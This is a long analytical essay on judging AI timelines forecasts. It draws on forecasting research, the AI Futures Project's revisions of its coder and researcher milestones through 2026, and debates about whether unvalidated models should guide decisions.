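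If forecasters who expect an early date give a benchmark result a 60% chance and those who expect a late date give it 45%, seeing that result should raise an undecided forecaster's probability of the early date only from 50% to 57%. Ten more results of the same kind would probably share a cause, like the four AI questions in the tournament, so they would add much less than ten independent pieces of evidence.

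Short-range questions also do not test the choice of threshold, as the previous section explained for time horizons. A forecaster who has been right about benchmarks probably deserves more attention on long-range questions than one who has been repeatedly wrong, but much less than the record alone would suggest.

### A procedure

An informal forecaster can still make the judgement much easier to test, without turning it into a model.

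1. **Write dated claims with probabilities.** "AI agents will be much better soon" can't fail. "There is a 70% chance that METR will report an 80% time horizon of at least 40 hours by 31 December 2027" can. If a milestone is too vague to measure, the forecaster can name a judge. One tournament question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.
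2. **Say what would count as a borderline case.** In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster had predicted in January that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer she thought this was clearly wrong, then found on checking that it was more ambiguous than she had assumed. Critics need the same discipline. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) sensibly registers predictions against AI 2027, including that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" by the end of 2027, but people could argue for years about "meaningfully".
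3. **Give the reasons and attach a prediction to each.** A forecaster who expects an early date because AI will speed up research should predict the speed-up as well as the date. If the speed-up fails to appear and the benchmarks rise anyway, the forecaster was right about the benchmarks for the wrong reason.
4. **State in advance what would change the forecast, and by how much.** For example, "If a trial with random assignment finds a speed-up below 1.5 at the end of 2027, I will move my median for the automated coder at least two years later." This also guards against the broken-leg excuse.
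5. **Let somebody else grade it.** The grader should agree to the scoring and averaging rules before the results arrive, and should score a few rival forecasts from the same date, including a plain extrapolation of the trend. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the forecaster was skilled or the questions were easy.

The number of predictions also matters. A forecaster whose 70% predictions each have only a 50% chance of coming true will still get at least seven out of ten right about 17% of the time. With 50 predictions, the chance of getting at least 35 right falls to about 0.3%, provided the predictions don't all depend on the same trend. A forecaster who makes ten independent predictions a year would need five years to make 50, and several of the dates in the current dispute will have passed by then.

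## Which has forecast better: models, judgement or the two together?

Few AI forecasts can yet be checked against results, but other fields have thousands that came due long ago. The AI Futures Project appeals to that kind of record to explain why it builds models. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives as a "best guess" that extrapolating quantitative trends has historically worked better than intuition alone, but it cites no study. The project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* makes a different claim, that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone".

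These claims need separate evidence. Trend extrapolation could be more accurate than expert judgement even if experts make a trend forecast worse when they adjust it. A good record for straight-line extrapolation doesn't automatically extend to a simulation with many guessed parameters.

### Clinicians and formulas

Psychologists have studied this question longest. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies in which professionals and formulas predicted the same things about people, such as a diagnosis or success at college. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies and the professionals did substantially better in 6–16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. More experienced professionals did no better against the formulas, and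 professionals did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview.

Grove and Meehl found that the professionals clearly beat the formula in only eight of the same 136 studies. They attributed these results to chance and to the professionals having more information than the formula, as in the broken-leg case.

The formulas usually got their weights from past cases with known outcomes. A parole formula, for instance, can use the records of thousands of released prisoners. Nobody can fit a formula for transformative AI this way, because there are no past cases.

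Dawes (1979) found in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* that a formula can predict well without fitted weights. In one of his examples, judges' predictions of graduate students' grades had a correlation of 0.33 with the real grades. Adding up the same information with equal weights gave a correlation of 0.60. People knew which facts mattered and in which direction, but they were bad at combining them consistently.

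That is encouraging for AI forecasters, who also have to combine many considerations without data on outcomes. But an equally weighted score only ranks cases. It can suggest that one student will do better than another, or that transformative AI looks closer this year than last. To turn a score into a date, forecasters have to know what score transformative AI requires, and Dawes's method doesn't provide that threshold.

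### Experts and "no change"

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts over nearly two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. For most questions, they gave the probabilities that something would stay roughly the same, increase or decrease. Tetlock compared their forecasts with simple rules, such as assuming the most recent change would continue. He found no area in which the experts clearly beat even crude extrapolation, and formal statistical models did better still.

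This is probably the best evidence for the AI Futures Project's claim, since political forecasters, like AI forecasters, work in a changing world with poor feedback. But Tetlock's rules did better on average over many questions, mostly about kinds of events that had happened before. Such rules are poorly suited to an event that can happen only once. The rule "no transformative AI next year" has been right every year so far, but it would miss the arrival of transformative AI, which is the event the forecast is meant to predict.

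A forecasting rule can have an excellent Brier score and still be useless for forecasting the event people care about. Suppose transformative AI arrives in the twentieth year of a series of annual forecasts. Someone who gave it a 0% chance every year gets an average Brier score of 0.050. Someone who gave it 5% every year gets 0.0475, which is hardly any better, although only the second person took the possibility seriously.

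### What technology costs can teach

The cost of a technology is a closer comparison, because it changes for some of the same reasons as AI performance: investment, competition and accumulated know-how. Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied how large the errors should be when someone extrapolates these costs. They assumed that the logarithm of the cost falls at a steady average rate, with a random shock each year. A forecaster estimates the rate from the last *m* years and extends it *τ* years ahead. In the simplest version, where one year's shock has no connection with the next,

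mean squared error = σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

Here σ is the typical size of a yearly shock. The *τ* term comes from future shocks. The *τ²/m* term comes from error in the estimated rate, whose effect on the forecast grows with distance.

Farmer and Lafond collected data on 66 technologies and tested the method on the 53 that had clearly been improving. They made forecasts from many points in the past, using the previous five years of data to predict up to 20 years ahead. A version of the formula that allows for shocks carrying over between years predicted the spread of the errors well. That is more useful than a good average score, because forecasters can then estimate how wrong a trend is likely to be before they use it.

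When a forecast extends as far ahead as the data extend back, the two terms in the formula are equal. Beyond that point, uncertainty about the slope dominates. In a footnote, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives a similar rule of thumb, that it is reasonable to guess a trend will last about as long as it already has. The paper strongly rejects extending this trend for 30 years with confidence, but acknowledges that its simulations run into the 2050s and beyond.

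The formula also gives the loss of accuracy from using a recent trend instead of a long one. For a forecast of time horizons five years ahead, the mean squared error is 8.6σ² with seven years of data, roughly what METR has. With only the last two years, it is 17.5σ², so the typical error is 43% larger. This assumes that the underlying growth rate never changed. If it rose in 2024, the older data will make the forecast too low, and the extra noise from using only recent data may be worth accepting.

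In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) took experts' past probabilistic forecasts for six energy technologies, produced forecasts from cost data for the same starting years, and checked both against actual costs in 2019. The data-based methods did better overall, but nearly all the forecasts from both sources were too pessimistic. The researchers suspected that new policies and markets had changed the whole energy sector. Trends fitted to earlier years could not include such a change, and most of the experts, who could have allowed for it, didn't allow enough.

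Some of the methods in that study extrapolate over time, and others use total production, on the theory that manufacturers learn by making things. In the second approach, if Q is everything produced so far and w is the strength of learning,

cost = a × Q^(−w)

If production grows exponentially, with Q proportional to e^(gt), the cost falls as e^(−wgt), which is also exponential in time. Past data therefore often can't distinguish the theory that cost depends on production from the theory that it depends on time. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both on 62 technologies and found that production gave slightly better forecasts than time.

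The AI Futures Model is closer to the production theory because it extrapolates time horizons as a function of effective compute rather than calendar time. The two methods will give different forecasts if the growth of effective compute changes. If that growth halved, a four-month doubling time would become eight months in a model based on effective compute but stay at four months in one based on calendar time.

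These studies give good reasons to extrapolate a measured quantity, such as time horizons, for a few years. But solar panels have a price at every stage, so forecasts of that price could be checked without a theory of when panels would become "transformative". The research doesn't show how long a time horizon an automated coder needs.

### Does a more complicated model help?

In *Simple versus complex forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2015) reviewed 32 papers with 97 comparisons between simple and complicated methods. They define a simple method as one that the people using the forecast can easily understand. The balance of evidence did not show that complexity improved accuracy in any of the papers. In the 25 papers that gave numbers, the complicated methods had 27% more error on average.

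Both authors had long argued for simple methods, but later evidence is more mixed. In the M4 Competition of 2018, forecasters predicted 100,000 series of mostly business and economic data. The winning method combined a standard statistical method with a neural network and beat the organisers' simple benchmark by nearly 10%. But it could learn from all 100,000 series at once, and that advantage is little help to someone who has data on a few dozen AI systems and only one outcome to predict.

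One reader of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* complained that the model had so many parameters that he had to trust whoever had estimated them, and that he couldn't find all the equations in one place. A developer replied that some parameters matter much more than others and that the website's five main sliders control the most important ones. The reader later summarised the model and found that the date for an automated coder depends mostly on the current doubling time, the required horizon and how superexponential the trend is. So up to that milestone, the simulation behaves much like the one-line forecast with an adjustable bend, and it has the weaknesses of both the forecast and the bend.

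Simple methods do well when the causes of a trend stay roughly the same, so Green and Armstrong's result doesn't settle how to forecast progress if AI takes over the research from humans. Extra equations usually increase the error, but a forecaster still needs some model of how much difference that change would make. Without one, the forecast leaves out the change that most of the dispute is about.

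### Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg

The AI Futures Project also writes, in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, that forecasts of artificial general intelligence based on the brain's computing power have "a surprisingly good track record". It singles out the dates forecast by Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind.

| Forecaster | When | Date given | Position in late 2026 |
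|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1988 | 2010 | Wrong |
| Moravec | 1999 | 2040 | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil | About 2000 | Late 2020s | Not yet due |
| Legg | About 2000 | Late 2020s | Not yet due |

Only one of the four dates has passed, and it was wrong. The project's members rate the other three well because they now expect artificial general intelligence around those dates or earlier. This is weak evidence that the dates are accurate, because the members are grading them against their own current forecast.

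Moravec's revision is also a problem for the method, because he changed his date by 30 years after only 11 had passed. If the technology arrives in 2029, the method's admirers can cite Kurzweil and Legg, but Moravec used the same general approach and his two dates will have been 19 years too early and 11 years too late. When a method can produce such different answers, some of its success is due to the choices each person made when using it.

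The larger risk is picking out the successful forecasters afterwards. Suppose 20 people each pick a year at random from a 50-year period. The chance that at least one lands within two years of the right answer is 88%, and the chance that at least two do is 61%. People will remember the ones who came close and look for what they had in common. Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg didn't choose at random, but plenty of others have published dates for human-level AI, so a few close forecasts would prove little.

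The project also claims, more cautiously, that these forecasts hold up well compared with what other people at the time "probably would have said". That could well be true, because a date in the 2020s was bold in 2000, but the project has no sample of other people's forecasts to test it against. The 95 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala collected would be a better starting point, since nobody picked them for having come close. Someone could sort them by method and compare the groups' accuracy as the predicted dates pass.

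One part of the record does favour extrapolation. Moravec's forecast of supercomputer speeds, which was off by only two years, extended a measured trend like those in the studies of technology costs.

### Recent AI forecasts

Forecasts of AI benchmarks allow a more direct comparison, and they mostly favour trend extrapolation over judgement. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, individual experts and superforecasters did not beat a simple extrapolation across all the resolved questions. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public expected much less progress than occurred, and AI experts came closer but still underestimated it.

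Extrapolation didn't get everything right either. In March 2025, Todd published figures for what "continuation of trend" would mean by the end of 2026, and progress was faster than that. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares candidate curves by how well they predict data withheld from the fit. On three of its four measures, including METR's time horizon, progress has sped up relative to a single straight line through the data since 2023. Two separate straight lines predicted best on those three. Epoch AI attributes the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Nothing in the first line showed that progress would speed up, so a forecaster who extended it would have missed the change.

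Todd found that leaders of AI companies were the main group whose forecasts were too optimistic. He says they were only a little too optimistic, but also that things they expected in six months took six to 18, and up to three times as long is more than a little. Still, they may have known about the new training methods before the results appeared in any published data, which could have helped them forecast better than a trend line. They also needed to raise money, which gave them a reason to exaggerate.

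### Correcting a forecast by hand

In business, people routinely adjust a model's forecasts. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) studied this practice in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, using more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. At each company, software predicted demand for a product, and planners could then change the prediction if they knew of something unusual, such as a promotion.

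Planners' adjustments improved forecast accuracy on average in three of the four companies. Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Planners probably made large adjustments when they had solid information, and small ones when they just felt that a number looked wrong. Upward adjustments were much less likely than downward ones to improve a forecast, and they were more often in the wrong direction. The researchers took this as a sign of optimism.

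Averaging model and human forecasts can also work. Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, compared statistical models with managers in five business forecasting tasks, such as predicting catalogue sales. An equal average of the two forecasts did better than either alone. The managers noticed things the model left out and the model was more consistent, so their errors partly cancelled.

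These results support the AI Futures Project's slogan about combining vibes and models more directly than its claim about trends. But planners find out within weeks or months whether an adjustment helped, so they can learn which of their hunches to trust. Someone who adjusts the forecast date for an automated coder doesn't get that feedback. The distinction between kinds of adjustment is still useful, because a forecaster who knows a specific fact that the model omits has a better reason to change the result than one who is merely uneasy about it.

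### Two adjustments in December 2025

By this standard, Lifland's adjustment of the automated coder's date from late 2030 to mid-2032 rests partly on a specific reason, a possible shortage of data, and partly on the general concern that the model may have undiscovered mistakes.

An undiscovered mistake could be making the date too late just as easily as too early. Lifland was glad he had made the same kind of adjustment to the AI 2027 model, because 2030 now looked more accurate to him than December 2028. But neither date had come yet, so he was judging his old adjustment by his new forecast.

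He made the forecast faster for the period after the automated coder, raising the chance of superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%. Some of his reasons were again specific: the model leaves out the help AI could give in designing and making chips, and companies with huge amounts of AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments. He also pushed back the date by which he was 90% sure the automated coder would have arrived, from 2062 to 2085.

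Kokotajlo's model and intuition conflicted more sharply. The model's median for an automated coder was 2029. His intuition was that the events of AI 2027 would happen in the same order, perhaps a year or two late, which would move the scenario's superhuman coder from March 2027 to 2028 or early 2029. He mostly went with the model, then added a year, which made his median 2030.

His final date was later than both the model's and the one his intuition suggested, which is odd for a combination of the two. Averaging them, as in Blattberg and Hoch's study, would have given a date slightly before the model's. He said he should err on the side of caution, which for him meant later dates.

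He also had a more specific argument for a slowdown. AI had improved faster since 2024, which he attributed to companies rapidly increasing the computation they used for reinforcement learning. Once reinforcement learning takes up most of the training computation, it can grow only as fast as the total, so he expected progress to fall back towards its older rate "starting about now". This is a good reason for an adjustment because it rests on a stated mechanism and other people can check whether the slowdown appears.

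Another of Kokotajlo's reasons was private information that suggested earlier dates. He planned to revisit the forecast within three months and expected to move it earlier, which breaks the rule that forecasters should make an expected revision straight away. Strictly, the rule applies to probabilities and not to medians, but his wording suggests that he was holding back part of what he believed.

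### Earlier again in April 2026

Three months later, both men changed direction and forecast earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The previous medians given in the update, late 2029 and early 2032, are slightly earlier than the ones in the December post.

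Much of the change came from data. Kokotajlo and Lifland switched to METR's newer task suite and added results for recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo's estimate of the current doubling time fell from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland's fell from 5.5 to 4.5. The slowdown Kokotajlo expected hadn't shown up yet, so he moved to earlier dates, as he had said in December he would if benchmark trends kept their pace.

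Kokotajlo also cut his guess of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. We can roughly calculate how much each change matters by assuming that the 80% horizon is now one hour, a working year is 2,000 hours and growth is a plain exponential.

| Doubling time | Horizon required | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 years | 69 months |
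| 4 months | 3 years | 50 months |
| 4 months | 1 year | 44 months |

About three-quarters of the change comes from the doubling time and a quarter from the new threshold. Kokotajlo's real median moved by less, partly because his model uses a superexponential curve. He changed the threshold, an input to the model, because of his impression of one AI system. This had a similar effect to overriding the model's date with his own judgement, as he had done before, but it is easier to overlook.

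The update also mentions evidence from outside the model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Researchers at AI companies were still predicting automated research sooner than the AI Futures Project did, and the project gave this some weight. In August, the project reported that its dates had become slightly earlier again. By then it had concluded that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses" and had also started using revenue and coding speed-ups to estimate the date.

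### And earlier still in November

The next revision was much larger. METR had investigated AI progress inside Anthropic and estimated that it was about twice as fast as the historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have been surprising. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. All of them now thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development.

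| Forecast made | Milestone | Lifland's median | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2030 | 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Mid-2032 | 2030 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | Mid-2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

The last milestone is harder than the automated coder because it requires research taste as well as coding. In December 2025, Lifland gave about a 10% chance that even an automated coder would exist by mid-2027.

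Both the model and the human forecasts had underestimated the speed-up. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive, the model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz says that the finding didn't surprise him and that others should have changed their views months earlier. He may be right, but he would need to show a number he wrote down beforehand to get credit for predicting it.

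The 1.7 figure is uncertain. It is close to 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. The same calculation gives 1.23 at the bottom of METR's range, which is within Greenblatt's prediction, and 2.4 at the top. Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might hold progress back.

To turn the new figure into dates, Lifland and colleagues used several methods.

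| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point on Epoch AI's capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations with a speed-up of 1.7 in November | February 2027 |

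The last method deserves some suspicion because it discards the great majority of the simulations and relies on the few that happened to match. Those few may be a good guide if the model was wrong because a parameter was set too cautiously. But if the model lacks some important process, they may match November's figure for the wrong reason and soon become inaccurate. The authors looked for the cause of the error but couldn't reach a strong conclusion. When they also required the simulations to match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecast dates became later.

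Most of the other methods are simple trend lines, as Green and Armstrong would recommend, but they aren't independent because they rely heavily on METR's estimate for one company and on what developers report about their own work. Naam argued the same month that such charts greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and would expect them all to be wrong in the same direction. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people are overreacting, and notes that small changes in the rate of acceleration can change the date dramatically.

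### Why none of these revisions settles the matter

If the November forecast proves right, Lifland and Kokotajlo were both wrong to choose later dates than the model gave in December, and Kokotajlo was wrong to distrust his intuition. Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo's original median of 2027 came from intuition. When they started writing the scenario, Kokotajlo felt that AI was already very good at most things except long tasks, and that developers mainly needed to train it for those. He held that date for about three years, gave it up largely because of arguments from models, and has now returned to roughly the same year.

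But a grader in December 2025 would have reached the opposite verdict. The newest model then forecast a superhuman coder in the early 2030s, so Lifland's earlier caution looked wise and Kokotajlo's 2027 forecast looked rash. The verdict reversed within 11 months, although in that time no superhuman coder arrived and none of the dates either man had given passed. Grading a forecast against a later forecast measures how opinion has moved, and the later opinion can be wrong too.

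Judging only by the distance between the median and the actual date, Kokotajlo's extra year will have helped if the automated coder arrives after about the start of 2030, and Lifland's will have helped if it arrives after about September 2031. If it arrives between those dates, Kokotajlo's adjustment will have improved the forecast and Lifland's will have made it worse. Two adjustments by colleagues who share data and ideas would still be weak evidence about whether judgement improves models in general, compared with the more than 60,000 forecasts that Fildes and colleagues had.

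The November forecast should be checkable by the end of 2027, by looking at whether any company has an AI that makes its human researchers unnecessary. However, the forecast assumes that nobody substantially slows development, and the forecasters are calling for such a slowdown. If governments or companies take their advice, the forecast can't be tested.

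## Should a forecast that cannot be validated guide decisions?

People have to make decisions before anyone can grade these forecasts. A government that waits until the end of 2027 to see whether AI can replace human researchers will have little time to prepare if the answer is yes. AI 2027 had almost a million visitors within weeks of its release, and titotal saw people base life decisions on it.

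He objected to this more than to any single fault in the model. In physics, he wrote, people generally want a model to have strong conceptual justification or empirical validation against existing data before they make decisions based on its predictions. He thought the AI 2027 timelines model had neither. He objects to people presenting a rough model as rigorous research, attaching it to a story and promoting both on podcasts, though he doesn't mind rough models as an intellectual exercise, or stories about the future. In December 2025, a reader asked him about the newer AI Futures Model. He applied the same standard in his reply the following month, saying he hadn't noticed any attempt to check it against actual data.

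titotal declined to give dates of his own because he thought they would only make people overconfident. He recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty about AI, and warned against actions that could "blow up in your face" if the forecast behind them turned out badly wrong.

No model of transformative AI clearly meets his standard, because nobody has data on the final step and experts dispute the concepts. Applied strictly, the standard rules out acting on any existing model that gives a date.

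### The least bad model

Eli Lifland, replying for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo, said theirs was still the "least bad" timelines model available and challenged critics to produce a better one. He thought such a model was worth publishing because it shows where its authors' estimates come from and gives other people something to build on. titotal could find the mistakes only because the code was public, which supports both points. But a model can be worth publishing, and very useful to critics, while deserving hardly any weight in a decision.

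Ben West, another commenter on titotal's critique, asked which models do have strong justification or validation, and said he was confused about how people should make decisions if none do. He added that "I'm going off my intuition" has no privileged status. He said intuition is another way to reach a view and should be compared with AI 2027, though it may turn out to be better. West is right that people who ignore the model still have to take a view. For example, someone who starts ten years of medical training is betting that doctors will still have work at the end of it.

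JWS, a commenter who had given titotal feedback on a draft, replied that a bad formal model can be worse than none. His examples included the economist Paul Samuelson's prediction that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one, and *Growth in a Time of Debt*, a paper that people used to justify austerity across Europe in the 2010s. The paper became much less convincing after critics found that a spreadsheet error had left several countries out of an average. JWS thought people could make decisions in other ways, such as using common-sense rules, or doing the calculation and then going with their gut.

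These cases show that numbers can make a weak argument too persuasive. They don't show how often this happens, because JWS chose cases that had gone wrong. West then explained that by "model" he had meant any reason for a view, including an intuition, so he and JWS disagreed less than it first seemed.

Gregory Lewis suggested that people who want to use models should use many, including some in which progress slows or stops, and give AI 2027 very little weight. That protects them from relying on one bad model, but they still have to choose which models to include. For example, titotal drew six curves to show that many different stories fit the data, and three of them reach Lifland's threshold for a superhuman coder by mid-2029. Giving the six equal weight makes the chance of reaching it by then 50%. Dropping the two fastest curves, which later measurements contradicted, lowers the chance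 to 25%. titotal endorsed none of the six, and nobody has shown that they are a fair sample of the possibilities.

Another commenter, Arepo, thought the evidence needed depends on the conclusion. If AI 2027 argues only that nobody should dismiss a 2027 date out of hand, that's reasonable, but it's much harder to defend moving a large share of the world's charitable money towards preparing for 2027. Arepo also feared that very early dates would be used to justify worse relations between the United States and China, making nuclear war more likely. This is a good answer to a reader who welcomed any alarm that goes viral, however weak the model behind it, because alarmed governments might race each other rather than cooperate on safety.

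### Climate economists had the same argument

Integrated assessment models combine a model of the climate with a model of the economy. The US government used three of them to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage in dollars from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (Pindyck 2015; journal version 2017) argues that these models give an illusion of knowledge and precision, and that even calling them "close to useless" for policy is generous.

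Pindyck's main example is the discount rate, which sets how much less a future loss counts than the same loss today. At a rate of 5%, $100 of damage in a hundred years counts as 76 cents now, while at 1% it counts as about $37. The economist William Nordhaus used a fairly high rate and estimated the social cost of carbon at $11 a ton, while Nicholas Stern used a low one and got results consistent with more than $200. Pindyck says that the choice of model matters little by comparison, so anyone who has settled on a discount rate hardly needs the model. Forecasts of AI have similar inputs. The shape chosen for the horizon curve and the horizon an automated coder is assumed to need largely determine the forecast date.

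The models also need a formula for how much warming harms the economy. In Nordhaus's model, the share of GDP that remains after *T* degrees of warming is

1 / (1 + π₁T + π₂T²)

Pindyck says that this formula has no basis in theory or data, and that *T*³ would be as easy to defend as *T*². If we drop the π₁ term and set π₂ so that both versions predict a 3% loss of GDP at 3°C, the squared version predicts an 11% loss at 6°C and the cubed version predicts 20%. Nobody has observed an economy after that much warming, so we can't use data to choose between the two figures.

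Some modellers hoped to deal with this through Monte Carlo sampling, which the AI Futures Project also uses. Pindyck answers that people learn nothing by putting arbitrary distributions into an arbitrary formula. In earlier work, he compared three distributions for future warming that had the same average and spread, yet implied very different amounts that society should pay to avoid the warming.

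He also describes the *Limits to Growth* models of the 1970s, which forecast that the world would soon run out of resources and grow poor. The models added growth rates to a simple argument that ignored prices. When a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, so people use less of it and look for substitutes. He thinks people trusted these models partly because running them took a computer. titotal similarly worried that readers would see all the graphs in AI 2027 and assume the forecast must be rigorous.

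Pindyck thinks the possibility of catastrophe is the main reason for a strict climate policy, and Resources' *Estimating the Social Cost of Carbon* says that opponents of such policies have misinterpreted him. He would ask experts how likely various disasters are and put their answers into a very simple calculation. In his illustration, there is a 20% chance that GDP falls by 10% in fifty years, a 10% chance that it falls by 30%, and a 5% chance that it falls by half, so the expected loss is 7.5% of GDP. Dividing the present value of avoiding that loss by the emissions cuts needed to avoid it gives a rough cost per ton.

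A forecast built from experts' probabilities wouldn't meet titotal's standard either, because nobody can validate those probabilities. But readers can see that it rests on opinion more easily than they could with a large simulation.

### Why some decisions need a number

Metcalf and Stock (2015), in *The Role of Integrated Assessment Models in Climate Policy*, argue that officials need a figure for the value of cutting carbon emissions, and that refusing to give one amounts to using zero. In 2006 the US highway safety agency left this value out of its fuel-economy rules because it considered the estimates too uncertain. An appeals court rejected this in 2008, saying that the value was "certainly not zero". The agency then proposed $7 a ton, the average of $14 and zero.

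Metcalf and Stock would judge such a figure mainly by the process that produces it. They want the process to use the best available science, state the figure's uncertainty, help researchers see what to study next, and be as free as possible from political pressure. They also want outsiders to be able to reproduce the figure and experts to review and update it regularly. The AI Futures Project does some of this, since it publishes its model and revises its forecasts every few months, but it has less of the outside review they want.

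Pindyck's 2015 paper proposes letting experts base their opinions on any models they like. Critics also object to asking experts for a figure while barring them from using the models, and ask why a spreadsheet would be allowed when Nordhaus's model wouldn't, but the proposal doesn't bar either.

Weyant (2017) points out in *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change* that many climate models never produce a single damage figure. They examine the effects of warming and the options for reducing it in some detail, which is useful even if nobody trusts an estimated price per ton of emissions. People can use models of AI progress the same way. A government might run the AI Futures Model to learn what would follow if AI doubled the speed of research, without accepting the date it forecasts.

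The argument that officials need a number applies only partly to AI. A carbon tax has to have a rate, but officials can require AI companies to report dangerous incidents without forecasting when transformative AI will arrive, because the rule makes sense whether that happens in 2028 or 2045. Forecasts matter more when preparing for one arrival date leaves less money or time to prepare for another.

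### Probabilities of extinction

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to estimates of how likely AI is to destroy humanity. They accept that such risks will be somewhat speculative, since concrete evidence may come too late. But they point out that governments have to set priorities and give little attention to some speculative risks, such as alien invasion. They use the term "pseudo-quantification" for turning speculation into numbers that seem authoritative.

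Their objection covers forecasts of rare, unique or distant events, except in purely physical systems. The exception makes sense because astronomers can use an asteroid's orbit to calculate the chance that it will hit the Earth. Insurers can estimate the risk of fire by counting past fires. For extinction from AI, there is no accepted theory for calculating the chance and there are no past cases to count. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and success at short-range forecasting hasn't shown whose long-range judgement to trust.

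Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that assigning probabilities to such events is useful and that the probabilities can help with policy. She discloses that she works for Metaculus. She argues that people can use probabilities to track who consistently makes accurate predictions about AI progress, and that they can use them alongside scenarios and predictions in words. The first argument works for questions such as what AI will be able to do next year, but not for extinction, because nobody would be left to score the forecast.

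According to *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive is enough to justify urgent research and precautions. Someone who accepts this doesn't have to settle whether the probability is 5% or 30%, but they still need a rough probability judgement to explain why AI passes the 1% mark and an alien invasion doesn't. The essay also leaves open which precautions to take. A 1% chance easily justifies more money for research, but a worldwide halt to AI training would cost far more and need a stronger case.

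### One grant and two dates

Suppose a foundation has one large grant to make and, for simplicity, that transformative AI will arrive in either 2028 or 2045. The foundation could hire experienced people to help governments prepare immediately. It could pay for scholarships, whose first graduates would start work in 2032. Or it could split the grant between a smaller team and fewer scholarships. I made up the scores below, where 100 is the most the money could achieve for each date.

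| Grant | AI arrives in 2028 | AI arrives in 2045 | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts now | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Scholarships | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Some of each | 65 | 70 | 35 |

The last column gives the most each grant could fall short of the best choice for whichever date turns out to be right. A foundation that didn't want to put a probability on 2028 could choose the grant with the smallest number in this column, a rule called minimax regret. It would then fund some of each, which does tolerably well for both dates.

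If the foundation gives the 2028 date a probability *p*, it can calculate expected scores instead:

- Experts now: 20 + 80*p*
- Scholarships: 100 − 100*p*
- Some of each: 70 − 5*p*

The compromise, some of each, is the best choice when *p* is between about 32% and 59%. Scholarships are best below that range, and hiring experts now is best above it. The best choice is the same whether *p* is 40% or 50%, so the foundation can make a good decision with a fairly rough forecast. But if *p* is only 10%, scholarships score 90 and the compromise scores 69.5, so choosing the compromise for safety would give up a lot.

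Lifland mostly agreed with titotal's advice against doing things that would go badly wrong if AI arrives late. But he thought it was hard to make plans robust to extreme uncertainty without at least a vague idea of how likely different futures are. He also noted that titotal had never said how likely he thought artificial general intelligence was by 2030.

The example supports Lifland's position. Even minimax regret, which uses no probabilities, depends on which dates go into the table. If the foundation leaves out 2028 because that date seems absurd, the method clearly favours scholarships, but the foundation has then made a judgement about how likely 2028 is.

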